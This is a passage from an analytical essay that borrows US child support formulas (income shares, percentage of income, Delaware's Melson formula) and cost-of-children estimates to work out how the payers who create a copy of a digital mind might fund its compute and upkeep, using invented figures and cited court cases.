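Families with high incomes save more and give more away, so they spend a smaller share of their income on anyone in the household. For the Judicial Council's draft review, the economist David Betson analysed spending by California families. Those with after-tax incomes of $60,000 to $90,000 a year spent 95 to 100 per cent of that income, while those with more than $180,000 spent 66.5 per cent.

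Judging by Betson's figures, California's 25 per cent band seems to cover incomes that are too high. Families with $7,501 to $10,000 a month spent only 83.9 per cent of their after-tax income, so the review suggests lowering the rate below 25 per cent at $7,500. Multiplying 25 per cent by 83.9 per cent gives about 21 per cent, which would cut the basic obligation in the invented example from $2,500 to about $2,100.

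For the lowest incomes in the table, the percentages are lower than the share of income that families actually spend on their children. California does this deliberately, to leave low-income payers enough to live on.

All of this evidence comes from households, and it is hard to see how it would apply to companies. Money that a family saves is not spent on the child that month, but a company that puts its profits into new chips may be buying what its existing copies need, or room for more copies. No survey shows how companies' spending on each copy changes as they get richer, so setting a percentage that falls as a company's income rises would be a policy choice without that kind of evidence.

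### The intact-family premise

Under income shares, a child is supposed to receive what it would have received if its parents had lived together and pooled their money. *Child Support Guideline Models by State* (2013), from the National Conference of State Legislatures, describes this as the same proportion of the parents' income. The Judicial Council describes it as the same amount of spending.

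The premise applies even to parents who have never lived together. The Judicial Council explains that children should not be worse off financially because their parents decided to live apart, whether or not the parents were ever married. So the intact family is a standard of comparison, even when no such family ever existed.

Some evidence suggests that the standard is realistic for families on modest incomes. The Judicial Council cites a US Department of Agriculture study of households with less than $59,200 a year before tax. In 2015, single parents in this group spent about $172,200 on raising one child from birth through age 17, and married couples spent $174,690. The amounts were similar, but the single parents generally had less income, so they spent a larger share of it. The choice between NCSL's wording and the Judicial Council's therefore affects what the standard means.

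Economists can observe millions of couples raising children together, but they have no comparable group of copiers, developers and hosts who pool their incomes to look after a copy. This lack of data is a more serious difficulty than the fact that the copier, developer and host never formed a household, since some parents who pay child support never did either.

The closest equivalent to an intact family might be a single company that builds a mind, copies it and runs the copies on its own machines. An economist could measure what this company spends on each copy. But parents' spending is a reasonable guide to what children should have partly because most parents want their children to do well. A company that runs copies for profit has a reason to spend money on a copy while it is useful, but little reason to do so once it is idle. If a guideline took such companies as its standard, the accounting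 firm's copy could lose most of its support at the end of the tax season, when it needs support most.

### What the original would have received

A better substitute may be the mind that was copied. Each month, the copy would get what the original would have received if nobody had copied it. This would protect a copy from the copier's decision to make it, much as the intact-family premise protects a child from its parents' decision to live apart. The rule also suits copies, which start with the original's memories and plans and would notice a sudden loss of runtime.

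Suppose the original used 1,000 accelerator-hours a month before the copying. At $2 an hour, the basic obligation is $2,000 a month. The payers split this in proportion to their incomes, so the copier owes $1,200, the developer $600 and the host $200. The total now depends on the original's recorded use, and the payers' incomes affect only how they split it.

To set the amount this way, a court would need:

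- The original's metered compute, memory, storage and speed over a long period, perhaps a year. Quantities are more useful than dollars because hardware prices change.
- What the original had by way of environment and company, and what these cost.
- How much of its runtime went on work for someone else. If the original spent 600 of its 1,000 accelerator-hours on the firm's accounts, a copy without a job might have a claim to all 1,000 or only to the other 400.
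- Any plans that the parties already had to slow, pause or retire the original.

The last item requires a forecast, and the parties who know most about the plans are the ones who would pay. Averaging over a year would at least discourage a copier from cutting the original's resources shortly before copying it. If the original was one of many instances of the same AI model, it may not have had a history of its own, and in that case the court would have to use the average for similar instances.

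The rule would also pass an original's bad treatment on to its copy. If the original got 100 accelerator-hours a month, the copy would have a claim to only 100, well below the assumed basic need of 700. This substitute therefore needs a separate minimum.

The rule also becomes very expensive when there are many copies. Ten copies at $2,000 each would cost $20,000 a month, twice what the three parties earn together. Parents with more children spend less on each one, but this rule would entitle every copy to an only child's standard of living. That is more than the intact-family premise requires of parents. A guideline that used the rule would need some limit based on what the payers can afford.

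### Simplicity, information and changes in income

The percentage model is easier to run. The Minnesota Child Support Task Force (2017) lists simplicity as an advantage, but faults the model for ignoring both the other parent's income and the smaller share of income that richer families spend on children. Alaskan officials told Noyes that collecting income information from two parents is harder than from one. Staff in Colorado, an income-shares state, agreed that their method takes longer but thought the results were more accurate and fair. Noyes adds that many percentage guidelines have become complicated over the years, as states added rules for rich and poor parents.

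For a copy, income shares would require accounts from three parties, who might be in different countries. The court could not calculate what any of them owed until it knew all three incomes. If it used a percentage of the copier's income instead, it could ignore the developer's accounts.

The models also give different results when one party's income changes. The next table applies California's percentages to the invented example, with Wisconsin's 17 per cent in the second column for comparison.

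| Situation | Copier at 17% | Copier, income shares | Developer, income shares | Host, income shares | Total, income shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original incomes | $1,020 | $1,500 | $750 | $250 | $2,500 |
| Developer's income rises to $8,000 | $1,020 | $1,200 | $1,599 | $200 | $2,999 |
| Copier's income falls to $2,000 | $340 | $500 | $750 | $250 | $1,500 |
| Copier's income falls to zero | $0 | $0 | $678 | $226 | $904 |

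When the developer's income rises, the copier and the host pay less, and the copy still gains $499. A payer's bill can therefore change even when its own income does not. The Minnesota task force lists this kind of dependence on the other parent's circumstances as a weakness of income shares.

The change can be very large if the developer is a big company. If the developer had an income of $1 million a month, the copier's bill would drop to $727. It could never go below $720, because the California rate approaches 12 per cent as combined income grows. The basic obligation would reach $122,040, about 87 times the copy's basic need. Running this copy nonstop at ordinary speed for a month costs only $2,880 in compute, which leaves much of the award with no obvious use.

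The bottom row is more worrying because the developer pays $72 less, rather than more, when the copier loses all its income. The payment falls because combined income has dropped to $4,000, where California applies a lower percentage to protect poor families. The copy gets $904, which doesn't cover its basic need, although the developer still has $3,000 a month.

California's reviewers noticed the same effect when the other parent's income rises. A parent who earns $2,500 a month would owe $488 if the other parent had no income. If the other parent earns $2,502, their combined income moves into the 25 per cent band and the first parent owes $625. The reviewers call this an anomaly, since a second income is supposed to reduce the first parent's payment or leave it unchanged. They suggest calculating support both with and without the other parent's income and charging the lower amount.

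That remedy helps poor parents, but it would increase the copy's shortfall. If only the developer's own $3,000 were counted, it would owe about $607 instead of $678. Neither model requires a solvent party to cover the share of one that has run out of money. For a copy whose copier has gone bankrupt, this may matter more than the difference between 17 and 25 per cent.

### Why most states use income shares

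Forty states and the District of Columbia use income shares to set child support. Another three, Delaware, Hawaii and Montana, use the Melson formula, according to Justia's *Child Support Laws and Forms*. That would leave seven states using a percentage of income, the same number NCSL gave in a 2018 presentation.

Some jurisdictions are hard to classify. Justia treats the District of Columbia as a hybrid, because it starts with a percentage of the payer's income and then reduces the result according to the recipient's income. New Hampshire called itself an income-shares state until a 2009 study at the state's own university concluded that New Hampshire's flat percentages made it a percentage state.

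States have mostly moved from percentage of income to income shares. Noyes found that seven switched between 2005 and 2009, and Illinois began using income shares in 2017. Noyes writes that states switched mainly to show what both parents contribute and to have a formula that could handle shared custody. Officials in Illinois told her that under their old model it looked as if "one parent is paying the other". In Georgia, a trial court held the percentage model unconstitutional because it left out the custodial parent's income. The ruling was overturned, but the state changed models in 2006 anyway.

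Little research supports the belief that the income shares model seems fairer. In her 2011 review, Noyes found no study that directly compared how fair people thought the models were. She relied partly on interviews with officials in ten states. Those in Colorado were convinced that parents pay more willingly when they understand the calculation, but she did not test this impression.

The surveys she did find asked people to judge invented cases, and the answers were mixed. In a 1985 telephone survey, respondents preferred to take both parents' resources into account. A 2009 study found no consistent favourite among the models, though its respondents favoured the percentage model when the paying parent had remarried or had another child.

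Showing each party's contribution is probably more useful with three payers than with two. If a court charged only the copier, the developer would appear to owe the copy nothing, and the copier would have an obvious reason to object. But the people in these surveys were thinking about mothers, fathers and children, and they might answer differently about an accounting firm and a data centre. In a 1999 survey that Noyes cites, most respondents began with what the child needed, while a substantial minority focused on the parents' incomes, where both models begin.

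## Basic needs first, then a share of the maker's standard of living

Of the three child support models, only the Melson formula has a separate step for the child's basic needs. With the invented figures, it gives the copy $2,240 a month. The income shares model gave $2,500, but that total came from the payers' incomes and would have been the same if the copy had needed twice as much.

### Delaware's formula

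Elwood Melson, a judge of the Delaware Family Court, first used his formula in a child support case in 1977. About a year later most of the court's judges were using it, and in January 1979 they unanimously made it the presumptive method for all support cases. Writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, Holland (1989), in *Dalton v. Clanton*, lists its three principles:

- Parents may keep enough income for their own most basic needs, which encourages them to go on working.
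- Until the children have the basics too, parents may keep nothing beyond that.
- If there is enough for everyone's basic needs, the children share in the rest, so that they benefit from the absent parent's higher standard of living.

Delaware Family Court's worksheet, *2026 Delaware Child Support Formula* (2026), lists the current amounts. Each parent subtracts a self-support allowance of $1,600 a month from gross income, along with pension contributions and a few other deductions. The child's basic need is $380 for the household plus $420 per child, or $800 for an only child. Some costs, such as childcare that a parent needs to work, are added. The parents split this need in proportion to their income above the allowance.

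Each parent then owes a standard-of-living adjustment, a percentage of what remains. It is 12 per cent for one child, 17 per cent for two, 21 per cent for three and two more percentage points for each additional child.

Here is the calculation for two invented parents whose only child lives with parent B, with no extra costs:

| Step | Parent A | Parent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gross income | $5,600 | $2,600 |
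| Left after the $1,600 allowance | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Share of the $800 need | $640 | $160 |
| Left after the need | $3,360 | $840 |
| 12% of the remainder | $403 | $101 |
| Total | $1,043 | $261 |

Parent A pays parent B $1,043 a month, and parent B spends the other $261 on the child directly.

The child's $800 is half of the adult's $1,600, and this is deliberate. The court's last full review, Delaware Family Court's *Delaware Child Support Formula Evaluation and Update* (2022), sets the child's allowance by comparing households of different sizes. It gives each member a standard value and raises the total to a power below one, because people who live together can share many costs. At the power Delaware chose, 0.69, a single parent with one child needs 1.5 times as much as an adult alone. (The figures imply that the first child counts as 0.8 of an adult, since 1.8 to the power 0.69 is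 1.5.)

A child costs half as much as an adult because the household already has a kitchen and heating. A copy needs its own chips whenever it runs, and payers don't already have chips to spare. So a guideline for copies could not set the basic need as a fraction of the payer's reserve. In the invented example, the copy's basic need is $1,400, which is more than the $1,000 reserve that each payer keeps.

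### The same steps for the copy

The $1,000 reserve and the 15 per cent standard-of-living share used here are both assumptions, though Delaware did use 15 per cent for one child in the 1980s (Horsey, 1989, *Shuba v. Division of Child Support Enforcement Ex Rel. Reese*). At that time its formula started from income after tax, as the invented example does. The state switched to gross income in 2018 and cut its percentages by a third.

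| Step | Copier | Developer | Host | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $6,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Left after the $1,000 reserve | $5,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $7,000 |
| Share of the $1,400 need | $1,000 | $400 | $0 | $1,400 |
| Left after the need | $4,000 | $1,600 | $0 | $5,600 |
| 15% of the remainder | $600 | $240 | $0 | $840 |
| Total | $1,600 | $640 | $0 | $2,240 |

If all of it went on compute, $2,240 would give the copy 560 hours of experience a month, or 18 hours and 40 minutes a day. The total follows a short equation:

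```
support = N + q × (T − N)
```

N is the basic need, T is the payers' combined income above their reserves, and q is the standard-of-living share. If T is smaller than N, the copy gets all of T and there is nothing left to share.

The Melson formula does much better than income shares when one payer runs out of money. Under income shares, the copy got only $904 when the copier lost all its income. Under the Melson formula, only the developer would have income above a reserve, so it would have to meet the copy's whole need. It would owe $1,400 plus 15 per cent of its remaining $600, or $1,490. The copy would lose a third of its support but still have enough to live on.

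Delaware wouldn't charge a parent that much, because its worksheet limits each parent's payment to 50 per cent of income above the allowance, or 35 per cent if the parent supports children in three or more households. The developer would therefore owe at most $1,000, and the copy would be $400 short. This limit is hard to reconcile with the principle that parents keep only the bare necessities until their children have the basics. In ten months of data from 2021 and 2022, when the limit was 45 per cent, it reduced 124 of 1,840 orders.

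The argument for the limit is that a payer, whether a person or a company, has little reason to earn more if it keeps nothing above subsistence. But a copy may have only the money to rely on, whereas a child whose support falls short normally still has a second parent at home. Under a 50 per cent limit, the three parties would need $2,800 above their reserves to be sure of covering a $1,400 need. A guideline for copies might do better to apply the limit only to the standard-of-living share.

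### Enough to live on, a share, or parity

The Melson formula sets the basic need and the standard-of-living share in separate steps, so anyone who adopts it has to decide whether a copy should get the share at all. A stricter rule would cover only the basic need of $1,400. A more generous rule might aim for parity, so that the copy lives as well as someone else does, and the amount would depend on who that person is.

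| Standard | Monthly amount | Hours of experience if all spent on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to live on | $1,400 | 350 |
| Parity with an original that used 1,000 accelerator-hours | $2,000 | 500 |
| Basic need plus a 15% share | $2,240 | 560 |
| Parity with the copier | $3,000 | 750 |

The last row splits the copier's $6,000 in two and leaves out the developer and host. The copy's half would buy slightly more than 720 hours of experience, the most that fits in a 30-day month at ordinary speed. Parity with the original gives the copy less than the Melson amount here, so parity isn't always the most generous standard.

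Some family law reformers have proposed a form of parity, in which child support equalises the living standards of a child's two homes. Suppose the paying parent has $4,000 a month after tax, the custodial parent has $2,000, and they have one child. On Delaware's scale, the home with the child needs 1.5 times as much as the other to reach the same standard of living. Equalising them would leave the paying parent with $2,400 of the combined $6,000 and the other home with $3,600, so the payment would be $1,600. Under California's formula, the paying parent would owe $1,000 on the same incomes, before any adjustment for the time the child spends in each home.

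Equalising would let the child live equally well in both homes, but the paying parent would give up 40 per cent of their income and keep only 40 cents of any extra dollar they earned. Much of the payment would also benefit the other parent. Paying parents in Delaware already complained that the more modest Melson formula gave custodial parents a windfall, while custodial parents complained that its awards were too low. The usual answer to the windfall complaint is that some spending on a child, such as heating the house, unavoidably benefits the adult who lives there too.

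This objection is weaker for copies. A host can assign accelerator-hours to one mind, and no one else, including the host, shares in the experience. The host might still profit from selling those hours, but an outsider could compare the price with market rates.

Splitting $6,000 equally between a copier and a copy gives them equal living standards only if their living costs are the same, which is plausible if the copier is a similar digital mind. A human copier has to pay for food and housing. If the human needed twice as much money to live equally well, the human would get $4,000 and the copy $2,000. If the copier is an accounting firm, it has no standard of living for the copy to share.

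Parity also doesn't guarantee enough to live on. A copier with four copies would have to split its $6,000 five ways, leaving each copy with $1,200, which is less than its basic need. So even a rule that aimed at parity would need the Melson formula's earlier steps, or some other minimum.

### Whether the reasons for sharing apply to copies

In the Shuba case, a father challenged the standard-of-living share of his child support. The father, a psychiatrist, had lived for about five months in the mother's $300-a-month apartment. They separated before the child was born, and he showed little interest in the child afterwards. He offered to pay $332 a month for the child's minimum needs, including $152 for day care, but the formula set support at $679. He argued that because the three had never lived together, the child had no shared standard of living to keep up, and the extra $347 was "tax free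 alimony" for the mother.

The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this. Horsey wrote that parentage was the controlling factor, and that making a child's share depend on whether its parents had set up home together would deny the child equal protection. The father would still have about $3,000 a month after paying.

A developer could make much the same argument against a copy that had only ever run on someone else's machines. The court's answer partly applies here too. If copies that a company keeps in its own data centre get a share of its means, it is hard to see why copies it has placed with an outside host should not. But the court could assume that a child has some claim on a parent's way of life, while it is disputed whether a copy has any such claim on its developer or copier.

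People often defend sharing by saying that a child should not lose out because of its parents' choices. A copy has less to lose in this sense, because it would not exist without the choice to copy. The psychiatrist's child also had less to lose, having never lived at a higher standard. The court was in effect comparing that child with other children of well-off fathers. The natural comparison for a copy is with the original and its other copies.

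Inequality between sibling copies is probably the best argument for giving a copy more than the minimum. Suppose a firm makes two copies in the same minute. It runs one for 480 hours a month because it has work for that copy, and runs the other, which has no work, for 350. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence differently. They add that equal status does not always call for equal treatment. Their examples include giving a life-saving treatment to the younger of two people, who will benefit more, and keeping a promise made to only one person.

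These exceptions do little to justify the gap between the two copies, whose interests are nearly identical on the first day. After a year apart they may want different things, and the working copy may have earned some of its extra hours. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies that come from illegal mass replication, to weaken the motive for making them. Cutting such copies' upkeep would strengthen that motive, because the copier would owe less.

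A child also suffers some indignity if it is poor while its parent is rich, especially if it spends weekends in the richer home. How far this applies to a copy depends on who made it. If an emulated person copies herself and keeps most of the money, the copy remembers the old apartment and friends and knows what it is missing. The accounting firm's copy has no such home to remember, but it could resent being treated worse than the other minds the firm runs. A guideline could therefore define the firm's "standard of living" as the way it treats those minds. The share would then bring the copy up to their level, however rich the firm was.

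Horsey also justifies the standard-of-living share as a way to make up for an estimate of children's needs that the trial court thought was "no doubt low". Delaware had not updated that estimate for about five years. Without day care, the psychiatrist's child would have had $180 a month, or $6 a day.

Estimates of a copy's needs are likely to be worse. In the invented example, the share adds $840 to an estimated need of $1,400, so the money would still cover a true need up to 60 per cent above the estimate. It would not cover a hundredfold underestimate, which is possible for an emulation that nobody has yet run. For a copy of a mind whose resource use the host has already metered, 60 per cent is a fairly comfortable margin.

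### Minds that gain unusually much from resources

More money helps a child up to a point that is roughly similar for most children. That point could vary far more among digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The term is their politer name for the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains vastly more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it.

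They describe several ways in which a digital mind could come to be like this:

- Its pleasures might not fade. Boredom and tolerance wear down most human enjoyments, and a designer could leave them out.
- Its pleasures might be stronger than any human's. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can cost an animal its whole future, while no single meal matters that much. An engineered mind need not have this imbalance. They call this idea more speculative.
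- It might want things that are trivially easy to provide. Their example is a preference that at least fourteen stars exist.
- It might run on faster hardware and so fit more life into each calendar year.

A mind that cared only about the fourteen stars would already have everything it wanted. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, that mind would have no basic needs, and a standard-of-living share would do it no good. A mind built for lasting bliss might need the same $1,400 as any other copy to get its 350 hours, but gain enormously from each further hour. To produce as much welfare as possible, the payers might have to give it nearly everything they had. Shulman and Bostrom write that if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, that would be a powerful argument for favouring the minds when energy is scarce.

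For ordinary children, a formula can add needs and shares into one sum because both roughly track how well the child will live. This does not hold for super-beneficiaries. On the invented incomes, the Melson formula would give the mind that wants only stars $1,050 a month, and would give the mind built for bliss $840 on top of the $1,400 it needs. The first mind gets the larger share because it needs nothing, which leaves the payers with more income to share. That looks wasteful for the first mind and stingy for the second. The formula does at least protect the payers, who know that the share will not exceed 15 per cent of their remaining income, however much a copy can enjoy.

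That protection is easier to defend in a support formula than in a theory of how society should distribute resources. Child support is a duty particular people owe to a particular child, and a parent does not owe more to a child who gets more joy out of toys. Bostrom and Shulman accept that parents can have special obligations to their own children even though other people's children have the same moral status. A super-beneficiary might still have a strong claim on public money, as Shulman and Bostrom warn, but a formula can set its makers' monthly payment without resolving that claim.

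A rule based on needs alone would also reward companies for building minds that want very little. An exact copy has the same wants as the original, so its maker could save on upkeep only by editing it first. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to design a mind's motivations, but they oppose making one that will probably suffer badly, whether or not it would later be glad to exist. A court should therefore consider how well an edited copy is doing as well as how much it asks for.

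Nobody can yet measure how much welfare an accelerator-hour adds to a particular mind. If the formula depended on such a measurement, payers would have a reason to argue that the copy gained very little, and the copy would have a reason to exaggerate. A standard share seems more workable, with a deviation for a plainly unusual mind.

### When the developer is very rich

Suppose the developer's size brings the three parties' combined income to $10 million a month. California's top-band formula sets the basic obligation for one copy at a fraction of that income, 0.12 + 1,200 ÷ income, which comes to $1,201,200 a month. Texas applies its 20 per cent only to the first $11,700 of a payer's monthly net resources, so the developer would owe $2,340 there, less than one five-hundredth of the California amount.

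The California amount would buy 600,600 accelerator-hours. Running the copy nonstop at ordinary speed takes only 1,440, so spending the full amount on this one copy would mean running it about 417 times as fast. If the chips could run it at that speed, it would live through nearly 35 years every month.

Delaware has no cap, and its courts have had to decide how much of a rich parent's income a child can claim. *Ford v. Ford* (Walsh, 1991) concerned a couple with three children. The father's income had grown from about $100,000 a year around the time of the divorce to more than $210,000. He was already paying the mortgage on the family home and the children's insurance, and had agreed to pay for their education. The Melson formula would have added $3,842.84 a month. The Family Court thought this too much and ordered $1,700, the amount the parents had agreed on as a temporary measure.

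The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that the formula gave an unfair result. Walsh reasoned that people can spend only so much on living well, and that they save income beyond that point. The statute's purpose, he wrote, was "child support, not wealth sharing". But the court sent the $1,700 figure back for reconsideration, because the Family Court had asked only whether the children lived as well as before the separation. The children were also entitled to benefit from their parents' later prosperity.

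For such cases, Walsh told courts to reverse the order of the formula's steps. They should first work out the children's "enhanced needs", meaning what it would reasonably cost for them to share in the richer parent's way of life, and then divide that cost according to what each parent can earn.

This approach gives the invented copy a fairly modest amount. Running the copy nonstop at ordinary speed would cost $2,880 for compute, $72 for working memory, $20 for storage and $45 for its environment, or $3,017 a month. Fifty hours with a companion who runs only for that purpose would raise the total to $3,217. More companions or a richer environment would add to this, but it would be very hard to reach $1.2 million without speeding the copy up or starting new copies.

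Delaware has since added a milder reduction for high incomes to the formula itself, because rich parents kept trying to rebut the formula. If a parent has more than $16,000 a month available for the standard-of-living share, the formula now ignores 30 per cent of the excess, which lowers the rate for one child from 12 per cent to 8.4 per cent on each further dollar. The share on $10 million is still about $840,000. The Family Court's 2022 review therefore says that parents can still argue, as in Ford, that the result distributes wealth instead of sharing a lifestyle.

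A hard cap like Texas's is simpler, though a court could still deviate from it and order more. It is difficult to borrow because the limit is in dollars and was designed with families in mind. The resulting $2,340 covers the invented copy's basic need with $940 to spare, but it would cover less than 2 per cent of the $140,000 a month needed by an emulation at the top of Carlsmith's plausible range.

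A cap for copies should therefore be a multiple of each copy's basic need, and should limit only what the copy gets beyond that need. Delaware does something similar for payers by setting its $16,000 threshold at ten times the self-support allowance, so the two rise together. If the cap were three times the basic need, the invented copy could get up to $4,200 a month, which would more than cover the $3,217 estimate.

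A very rich developer could also give the copy security, which a larger monthly payment does not provide. Karnofsky's rule would require a 70-year prepaid contract costing $1,176,000, which is less than one month of the California award and less than four days of the parties' combined income. The father in Ford had agreed to something comparable for his children, a $1 million insurance policy on his life.

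## Estimating what one copy costs, and what many cost

The hypothetical copy's basic need of $1,400 a month is the cost of running it on its own chips. In practice, a copy will often share hardware with its original or with other copies, so its cost depends on how the shared expense is divided. Economists who estimate the cost of children have the same problem with housing, which the whole family shares, and they still disagree about how to solve it.

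### Why household bills do not show a child's cost

A family's bills show how much it spent on rent and groceries, but not who benefited. The Judicial Council of California's draft review gives two reasons why this is hard to work out. First, each person eats their own share of the food, but parents who buy $100 of groceries would have to watch every meal to know how much went to the child. Second, the whole family uses shelter and heating at once, and economists have no agreed way to divide their value among its members. Comanor (2024), in *Why Does Child Support Go Unpaid?*, cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of household spending is easy to assign to particular members.

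Nearly all American estimates use the federal Consumer Expenditure Survey, which asks roughly 6,000 households each quarter about hundreds of kinds of purchase. It is the most detailed source available, but its response rate has fallen from about 67 to about 40 per cent in ten years, and people who respond tend to leave purchases out. Even perfect answers would describe whole households, so economists need a way to separate out the child's share.

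### Equal food shares and equal spending on adult goods

Two of the main methods estimate how much less money a childless couple would need to live as well as a couple with a child. They use different measures of whether two families live equally well.

The Engel method compares households by the share of their spending that goes on food. In 1895 the statistician Ernst Engel reported that this share fell as Belgian workers' families became richer and rose as they became larger, so he took a high food share as a sign of a low standard of living. To apply the method to a family with children, an economist estimates the total spending of a childless couple with the same food share and treats the difference between the two households' total spending as the cost of the children. In an example Comanor takes from an influential 1984 study by Thomas Espenshade, a childless couple spent $6,091 and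 a family with two children needed $12,220 to reach the same standard of living, so the two children cost $6,129.

The Rothbarth method is based instead on how much parents spend on things that only adults use. Erwin Rothbarth devised it during the Second World War, while working out for the British government how vouchers should vary with family size. He expected parents to cover a child's costs by spending less on themselves. Earlier studies used spending on alcohol, tobacco and adult clothing, but recent ones use only adult clothing.

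The economist David Betson applied both methods to California families for the Judicial Council. For a couple with one child and $80,000 of spending a year, the Rothbarth method puts the child's cost at 23.2 per cent, or $18,560. The Engel method gives 27.5 per cent, or $22,000. If one drops a term that makes little difference to the results, Betson's equations for one child reduce to:

```
child's share of spending = 1 − (2 ÷ 3)^e
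```

The 2 and 3 are the numbers of people in the household without and with the child. The higher the exponent e, the less they can share. If e is 1, they share nothing and the child costs a third of the total, as much as each parent. If e is 0, they can share everything fully and the child costs nothing. Betson's California results imply an e of about 0.63 for Rothbarth and 0.78 for Engel. Delaware's exponent of 0.69 is similar.

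Economists generally think the Engel method overstates the cost of children. Food makes up an unusually large part of what a child needs, so a family with children may spend a high share of its budget on food even if the parents are no worse off. Economists generally think the Rothbarth method understates the cost. When parents share meals and rooms with a child, they may spend relatively more on things they don't have to share, such as clothes, which makes them look better off than they are.

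Comanor thinks the Rothbarth method instead overestimates what a child costs. It assumes people want the same things after having a child as before. If new parents lose interest in clothes, the method treats them as poorer and adds the difference to the child's cost. It also treats sharing a home with one's child as a loss to the parents. Comanor argues that this makes the estimate too high if the child can use the home without taking anything away from them.

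### Pricing the child's part of each expense

The direct method adds up what parents buy only for the child, then assigns the child a share of their other spending. The US Department of Agriculture used it for decades. It relied on model diets for people of different ages to estimate food costs. For transport, it deducted a quarter of the cost as work-related and split the rest equally among household members.

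The method of counting housing affects the estimate most. In a direct estimate for California's previous review, one child accounted for 22.5 per cent of household spending when the child's housing cost was the price of an extra bedroom, and 28.8 per cent when the whole housing bill was divided by the number of people. On annual spending of $80,000, the difference is $5,040.

Dividing a family's housing costs equally among its members probably overstates the cost of a child, since a family doesn't need another kitchen when a child arrives. The Department of Agriculture once used this method, and economists widely regarded its estimates as too high. It later switched to counting the cost of an extra bedroom. Comanor thinks this estimate is still too high because he finds little evidence that most families pay for one.

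### How far the estimates agree

The Judicial Council reports 26 estimates of the share of spending that goes on one child. They range from 18.3 to 33 per cent, with 19 of them between 21 and 26 per cent. (The accompanying table lists only 24 estimates, 18 of them in the narrower range.) California follows a test from a 1990 federal report, under which a guideline amount is acceptable if it falls between the lowest and highest credible estimates. The state's 25 per cent rate is well within those limits.

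This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Betson produced 13 of the 24 estimates in the table and almost all of them rely on the same survey. Changing the survey's questions can also change the results substantially. Betson's national Rothbarth estimate fell from 24.9 per cent with 2013–2019 data to 18.3 per cent with 2018–2024 data. American parents seem unlikely to have cut their children's share by a quarter so quickly. Betson thinks the main cause was a new way of asking about clothes, though the pandemic may have contributed.

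### Comanor's lower figures

Comanor gets much lower figures by comparing what similar households with and without children spend. *The Monetary Cost of Raising Children* (Comanor, Sarro and Rogers, 2015) sets out the method. It estimates how much more the households with children spend in each category, then adds up these increases to get the cost of a child.

The table below gives annual costs for one child of a married couple, in 2024 dollars, from Comanor's 2024 article.

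| Average household income | Extra spending (Comanor) | Rothbarth method | Department of Agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,491 | $4,703 | $8,942 | $14,301 |
| $104,908 | $6,529 | $14,766 | $19,906 |
| $231,273 | $15,313 | $23,196 | $33,979 |

Comanor and colleagues illustrate the difference with a couple in a two-bedroom flat who turn their den into a nursery. The rent stays the same, so they put the child's housing cost at zero. They accept that giving up the den is a real loss to the parents, but say nobody can measure it, because people with and without children may value a den quite differently.

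The Judicial Council objects that Comanor's data are old, that his results "appear unrealistically low", and that no state uses them. It also objects that the results can't be compared with the other studies because he did not publish them as percentages of spending. Comanor had already answered similar criticism by arguing that an unexpected answer is no reason to reject a method unless one was sure of the right answer beforehand. This is a fair reply, and the lack of states using his figures is weak evidence about their accuracy.

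A better objection is that families with similar incomes have similar amounts to spend. If parents give up $200 of restaurant meals and spend the money on their child's food, the family's food bill doesn't change, so Comanor's method measures no cost for that food. The Judicial Council also cites MIT's basic budgets for California, in which adding a child to a two-adult household raises the budget by $12,605 a year, even without childcare and medical costs. That is almost twice Comanor's figure for a middle-income family, but the MIT budgets estimate what people need at California prices, while Comanor measures what families across the country spend.

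### Three costs for a copy on a shared server

Suppose a server costs $1,400 a month when it runs only the original, and $1,900 when it also runs a copy. These figures are invented. The copy's cost could be any of the following:

| Way of counting | Calculation | Copy's monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| At the margin | $1,900 − $1,400 | $500 |
| Per head | $1,900 ÷ 2 | $950 |
| Standing alone | One mind on the server | $1,400 |

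All three are correct, but they suit different purposes. The marginal cost is the right figure for deciding whether to make the copy, or for repaying a host that already runs the original and is certain to keep running it. Comanor and colleagues argue similarly that parents decide whether to have a child by comparing the added benefit with the added cost, and that the same measure should apply for as long as the parents support the child.

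However, charging marginal cost works only if someone else pays for the rest of the server. Stopping either the original or the copy would save $500, so if each mind's payers contributed only its marginal cost, the host would receive $1,000 towards a bill of $1,900.

The per-head cost is better for dividing the bill when different people support the two minds, because it covers the whole $1,900 and treats the minds alike. But it depends on who else is on the server. If the original moved to another host, the copy's cost would rise from $950 to $1,400, though its needs had not changed.

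The stand-alone cost is a safer basis for a guaranteed minimum or a copier's bond, because it is what the copy would need if it were the only mind left. The copier may well intend to retire the original, and an award of $500 would then cover barely a third of the copy's basic needs.

But paying the stand-alone cost of $1,400 every month would overpay a host that spends only $500 more because of the copy. Comanor similarly argues that when child support awards exceed the cost of a child, custody becomes a financial asset and the paying parent comes to resent funding it. The host would make $900 a month from the copy and have a reason to encourage more copying. A guideline could avoid this by charging the payers $950 while the server is shared, and requiring security for the other $450 in case the original leaves.

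Hosts could measure the cost of copies much more easily than economists can measure the cost of children. Comanor and colleagues say the ideal comparison would be the same household with and without children. No survey can provide that, but a host can meter a server before and after copying.

The host can also put a price on idle server time, its equivalent of the parents' den. If the server was idle for half the month, a copy that used those hours might add almost nothing to the bill. But unlike the parents, the host could have rented those hours to someone else at a price it can look up. A host that turns away a paying customer to run the copy should count the lost rent as part of the copy's cost.

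### What copies can share

How much copies save by sharing a server depends partly on how their minds work. Most current language models are transformers, whose weights normally stay the same while the model is running. The chips have to read these weights from memory to produce each word or piece of a word. When several copies run together, they can share one set of weights in memory, and the chips can read each weight once and use it for all of them, which engineers call batching.

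Each copy also needs its own state. A transformer uses a key-value cache to store intermediate results for everything in its current context, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The cache grows with the copy's context, and because copies with different experiences need different caches, the chips usually have to read each one separately. The calculations for each copy are separate too. On a lightly loaded server, these may fit into time that the chips would otherwise spend waiting for memory, but on a busy server each further copy adds to the work.

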